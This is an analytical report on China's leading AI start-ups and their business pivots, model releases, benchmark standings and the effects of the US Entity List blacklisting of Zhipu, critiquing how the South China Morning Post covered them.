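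In mid-2026 01.AI still built no foundation models. It had about 240 employees and sold data software that ran on other companies' models, including Zhipu's. It hoped to list in Hong Kong in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*.

**Baichuan** narrowed its business in April 2025, when Wang announced that it would concentrate on helping doctors and medical researchers. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) linked the move to DeepSeek. Baichuan was still working on medicine in late 2026. A co-founder, Hong Tao, had already left for "personal reasons", the Post reported in December 2024. Jiang's *Chinese AI start-up Baichuan loses co-founder in latest industry shake-up* relied on a company statement and credited 36Kr with the news. It also mentioned the price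 war and other exits, which are useful context but don't show why Hong left. Another co-founder, Xie Jian, was leaving by July 2025, according to *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides, Big Tech Rejoices, Manus Moves to Singapore* in the newsletter aiproem.

**Moonshot** had spent heavily on advertising its Kimi chatbot but stopped in February 2025, according to *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The article's explanation is that enthusiasm for DeepSeek was bringing Kimi new users anyway. That July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 as an open-weight model. The technical details in Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* come from the company's blog. K2 has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so running it takes much less computation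 than its size suggests.

Chen's explanation of the release is misleading. The article says open-sourcing gives the public a program's source code, but the important part of K2's release was the trained parameters, which don't show what data Moonshot used to train the model.

By 2026 other companies were building on Kimi. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, had based one of its own models on it.

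**MiniMax** first made its money from consumer apps, mostly abroad. Its Talkie app lets users chat with invented characters, and Hailuo lets them make videos. Liu (2026), in *China's tech firms push beyond hardware to power the global AI boom*, reported that MiniMax earned US$57.7 million, or 73 per cent of its revenue, outside mainland China in 2025. The figure came from the company's accounts and is consistent with its total revenue of about US$79 million. Liu also reported that MiniMax's open-weight M2 was the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between many companies' models. The article relied on MiniMax for that claim.

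**StepFun** moved towards devices and cars, working with companies including the carmaker Geely. The Post's main contribution was its July story about StepFun's AI phone. StepFun still develops its own models, but it now also competes with companies that have sold phones for decades.

**Zhipu** used to depend on businesses and government bodies that wanted a model installed on their own computers. Its coding subscription brought in individual programmers as well. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that Zhipu would spend two years on frontier research and would not chase quick income from applications. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) is a reliable account of what Tang wrote, because the Post saw the letter. Tang described AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "the aggregation of all human intelligence". The headline seems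 to imply that the letter protected Zhipu's shares, but the evidence is one day when they barely moved, and four days later they fell 28 per cent.

### Was this consolidation?

Analysts had forecast a shake-out even before the price war. When China had at least 100 large language models, Pan's *China’s crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout* quoted Su Lian Jye of the research firm Omdia, who expected the high cost of computing to push smaller companies out. The article also suggested that start-ups would turn to applications that earn money, as 01.AI did.

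None of the six tigers has merged with another or sold itself to a larger company, as "consolidation" usually implies. The nearest case is the transfer of 01.AI's staff to Alibaba, which 01.AI survived.

Some tigers left the race to build the best general models. Caixin (2025) wrote in December that "several" had dropped out, while Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot carried on. 01.AI clearly dropped out, and so did Baichuan if medical models don't count. StepFun is hard to count as a dropout. It attracted less attention than Moonshot or Zhipu in 2025, but it raised more than 5 billion yuan a few weeks after Caixin's article and kept releasing models.

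In March 2025, Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive as major model developers in China, according to TechNode (2025). He had just taken 01.AI out of that contest and had an interest in believing that it couldn't be won. By mid-July 2026, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. They came from three tigers (MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu) and from Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, but none came from Alibaba or ByteDance. OpenRouter's figures cover developers and miss most ordinary users in China, but they don't appear to show a market of only three companies.

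### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the "DeepSeek moment"

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. Two weeks later the Post described it as the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, and reported that some people were calling it a new "DeepSeek moment". *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) relied mainly on Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who had used the model all day and found it good enough for everyday coding.

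Moonshot overtook it within five weeks. On 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Artificial Analysis also compares models on practical work using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. K3 scored 1668, GLM-5.2 1514 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1494. Under the standard Elo formula, K3 would beat GLM-5.2 about 71 per cent of the time, while GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 would be almost even. K3 also ranked first on the Arena leaderboard for front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger successors to the two models that led K3 in July, so neither Chinese result describes the frontier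 in December.

The ratings support the Post's report that GLM-5.2 was a strong model at a low price, but they don't show that it had the impact of DeepSeek's January 2025 release, which wiped almost US$600 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value in a day and led companies such as 01.AI to abandon their plans. Velloso's praise is informed but reflects one programmer's experience. The timing also helped Zhipu. Shen's article noted that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 the day before GLM-5.2 came out, to comply with a US government order. Some of the enthusiasm may therefore have come from programmers who had just lost the best alternative.

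The label "DeepSeek moment" is also becoming overused. *Nature* had already called Kimi K2 "another DeepSeek moment" in July 2025, as KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China’s next “DeepSeek moment”?* noted, and K3 drew similar comparisons a year later. The Post did put the phrase in quotation marks. Of the three, K3 fits the label best. Fortune (2026) covered its launch as a possible shock to the markets, and OpenAI cut its prices sharply the following month, though GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 had been adding to the same pressure.

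### Safety in the coverage

The Post gives the tigers' safety practices much less prominence than their products and money. "AI safety governance" is one of 15 keywords attached to its July story about Tang Jie's letter, but the headline and opening are about share prices and AGI. The launch stories on Kimi K2 and GLM-5.2 lead with performance and cost. The reprinted K2 story mentions safety tests only at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had delayed an open model to allow more of them. A story could usefully have led with what Moonshot did to test K2 for dangerous uses, because a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

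## What did the US blacklisting of Zhipu change?

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in January 2025. The Post reported Zhipu's prediction that this would make little difference, and the company's accounts mostly support it. Revenue more than doubled that year, and Zhipu spent far more than before on rented computing power. The clearest harm was that Americans could not invest in Zhipu until its shares began trading. The controls that apply to every Chinese company probably matter more to the tigers, and they became stricter in November 2026.

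### How the Entity List works

Anyone supplying a company on the Entity List needs a licence for all goods, software and technology that fall under US export rules. The rules cover American products anywhere in the world, as well as foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or were made using certain American technology.

An American shop needs a licence to sell Zhipu an ordinary laptop that it could normally sell to other companies in Beijing without one. It has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. A distributor in Malaysia would also have to apply to sell the laptop to Zhipu, as would a Chinese company that already owned it. BIS reviews these applications with a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to.

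A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies go on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The blacklist restricts what a company can buy but not what it can sell. American programmers can still subscribe to Zhipu's coding service or download its open-weight models. Zhipu's engineers can still read published research and use open-source software, which the export rules exempt. Zhipu could also keep renting computing power, because US officials have generally treated the remote use of a chip as a service rather than an export.

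The Entity List does not regulate investment either. But a separate US rule on investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025, is stricter for companies on the list, and this mattered for Zhipu.

### What the government published

BIS announced the additions on 15 January 2025, and they took effect the next day under two rules. The rule that named Zhipu added 11 organisations in China (Federal Register, 2025). Ten were Zhipu and its subsidiaries, and the other was a Beijing company helping to develop lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips.

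The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), added 14 organisations in China and two in Singapore. Most belonged to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that the US government suspected of supplying Huawei. This rule was stricter because it extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made products through a provision called footnote 4, which can cover a chip made in Taiwan with American tools. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article about the blacklisting, mistakenly reported that footnote 4 also applied to Zhipu, whose entries don't include it.

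The government gave a one-sentence reason for blacklisting the ten Zhipu companies, saying they advanced China's military modernisation through the "development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The government named no military customer, contract or project. The legal standard for adding a company is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but the committee doesn't have to publish those facts and didn't in this case.

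A press release the Bureau of Industry and Security issued that day, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), discussed Sophgo but didn't mention Zhipu.

The government published no evidence for the accusation, so outsiders cannot check it. The accusation may still be true, since the government may have relied on secret intelligence. The same sentence covers subsidiaries with very different businesses, including Beijing Lingxin, which makes AI companions. Perhaps the committee included the subsidiaries so that Zhipu could not buy restricted goods through them.

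Zhipu replied the same night that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not materially affect its business. The full statement, which Geopolitechs published in Chinese and English, is mostly about Zhipu's models and its origins at Tsinghua University. It never mentions the military, so it doesn't answer the government's accusation beyond denying it.

### How the Post reported it

Jiang covered the story for the Post on 16 January. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, listed the article among technology news under the headline *Tech war: US adds Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu to trade blacklist before Biden's exit*. *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity* (2025), published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report with credit to the Post, appears to be the same article.

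The article correctly reports that 25 of the blacklisted companies are based in China and two in Singapore. It quotes Zhipu's denial accurately and covers that week's new chip controls. It also includes the Post's own revelation, from a week earlier, that the chipmaker TSMC had stopped doing business with PowerAIR, one of the two Singapore companies.

The article discloses the Post's conflict of interest better than the paper usually does, because it states both that Alibaba is an investor in Zhipu and that Alibaba owns the Post.

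Its account of the government's case is weaker. The article says the United States accused all 27 companies of supporting China's military advance, but it doesn't give the specific reason for blacklisting Zhipu or mention that the government had published no evidence. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) did better on the first point, giving separate reasons for blacklisting the Zhipu companies, the lithography firm and the Sophgo group.

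The Post also understates the Entity List's restrictions. It says blacklisted companies are "barred from buying technology from US businesses" without special approval, but doesn't mention that sellers in other countries often need a licence too, or that BIS usually refuses to grant one. Another Reuters report, in BusinessWorld, said licences are "generally denied".

Finally, the article repeats Zhipu's claim that the blacklisting would have no substantial impact, without an outside opinion on it. The Post attributed the claim properly, and nobody could have tested it after one day, though it can be tested now.

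### Was Zhipu right?

Zhipu said it was confident because it had all the core technology for building large models. But training a model also takes huge numbers of chips, which Zhipu doesn't make. In the first half of 2025, computing services accounted for 72 per cent of its research and development spending.

The company's IPO prospectus, published in December 2025, is a better source than a statement written in one night, because directors can be held liable for false claims in it. Readers can use it to compare the six months after the blacklisting with the same months of the previous year.

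| Million yuan | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 44.9 | 190.9 |
| Computing services for research | 603.2 | 1,145.1 |
| Capital spending | 104.5 | 23.9 |
| Overseas revenue from models installed for customers | 0 | 18.8 |

Zhipu spent 90 per cent more on computing services after the blacklisting than a year earlier, so it could evidently still rent computing power. It was probably moving from buying hardware to renting it anyway, because its capital spending, which includes computing hardware, had already fallen by about three-quarters in 2024. The later fall in capital spending may therefore not be an effect of the blacklisting.

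MLex, a regulatory news service, predicted in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) that the blacklisting would damage business confidence as well as cooperation. Judging by the overseas figures, Zhipu's foreign customers, most of them in Southeast Asia, don't seem to have been deterred, although the sums were small. Some of the revenue may even have come from the United States, which the prospectus includes in an "other" category worth 0.9 million yuan.

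For 2025 as a whole, Zhipu's revenue grew by 132 per cent, compared with 151 per cent in 2024. MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, grew by about 160 per cent. The difference is too small to attribute to the blacklisting, especially as MiniMax sold mainly to consumers abroad and Zhipu mainly to organisations in China. Zhipu's revenue did not collapse, but these figures can't show how fast it would have grown without the blacklisting.

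Zhipu also claimed in the prospectus that the blacklisting had no material effect because it had not relied on any items covered by US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. That claim deserves some doubt, since Zhipu and Tsinghua trained GLM-130B, a model Zhipu boasts about in its own statement, on Nvidia A100 chips in 2022. The company may mean that it rented such chips and didn't buy them, but then it still depended on American technology through its suppliers. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Zhipu warns that export controls could affect the price and supply of the computing services it uses.

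Chinese chips are a partial substitute for Nvidia's. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. This is progress, but GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's main language models. Zhipu also reports in its prospectus that its models work with more than 40 chip platforms. But running a finished model on a chip is much easier than training one on it, so this is weak evidence that Zhipu could train its best models without Nvidia.

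Zhipu ran short of computing power in early 2026, but so did Moonshot, which was not on the Entity List, so Zhipu's shortage was not necessarily due to its listing. Rapid growth in demand and the general chip controls affected both companies.

Those general controls date from October 2022, and the US government tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. They already required a licence to sell Nvidia's most advanced chips to any company in China, so blacklisting Zhipu did little more to restrict its access to them. It had more effect on Zhipu's access to weaker chips, ordinary equipment and software, which other Chinese companies could often buy freely. The blacklisting also means Zhipu may benefit less than its rivals if Washington relaxes the general controls.

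The effect on investment is much easier to identify. Without the blacklisting, the US investment rule would have let Americans buy shares in Zhipu while it was private, as long as they notified the government. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule prohibited new investments of this kind, with few exceptions. In a notice to the Hong Kong exchange on 19 December 2025, Zhipu (listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology) therefore excluded Americans from its share offering. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, so Americans could buy Zhipu's shares from other investors once trading began on 8 January 2026.

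Between the blacklisting and the end of March 2025, Zhipu announced investments totalling at least 1.8 billion yuan from state-backed groups in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Local governments may have wanted to support a company that Washington had singled out, but they were investing heavily in AI anyway.

### Pressure on the other tigers

Zhipu seems to be the only tiger on the Entity List as of early December 2026. The next large group of Chinese AI organisations joined the list in March 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security added 80 entities from several countries, according to its *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had led work on large models, and subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, but no other tiger.

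Zhipu was the first of the newer start-ups founded to build large models to be blacklisted, but the US government had already blacklisted three of the "old dragons", SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, in October 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. Some reports exaggerate how new Zhipu's case was. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, described it as the first Chinese AI unicorn on the list.

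The other tigers have faced accusations instead. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Zhipu, of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

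Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objected because its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and because it doesn't offer Claude in China. Breaching those terms does not in itself breach export controls, though Anthropic used the case to argue for keeping the controls strict.

Anthropic is well placed to know who used its service, but it also competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. Even if its numbers are right, they don't measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Because Alibaba is an investor in both Moonshot and MiniMax, the Post's coverage of the dispute needs the kind of disclosure it gave in its story on Zhipu.

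In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, a White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on restricted Nvidia chips. This is a more serious charge than distillation, but whether the alleged use was illegal depends on where the chips were. Smuggling them into China would break US export rules, but renting them in a data centre outside China was generally legal at the time, and several Chinese AI companies did so. A report that Moonshot used restricted chips is therefore incomplete unless it explains how the company got access to them.

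The US government has since restricted the rental route. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule applies whether or not the Chinese customer is on the Entity List.

The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The estimate must include intermediate versions such as Kimi K2.5 as major releases, because K2 and K3 were already a year apart. It is also a worst case, since the rule requires licences for the rentals but doesn't ban them outright. Still, it suggests that Moonshot relies heavily on chips outside China.

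The new rule could also undermine Zhipu's reassurance to investors. In the prospectus, its directors expected no material harm from the blacklisting in the near future, provided that US export restrictions did not expand. Zhipu had specifically warned that Washington might restrict the renting of computing power, and Washington imposed such a restriction eleven months later.
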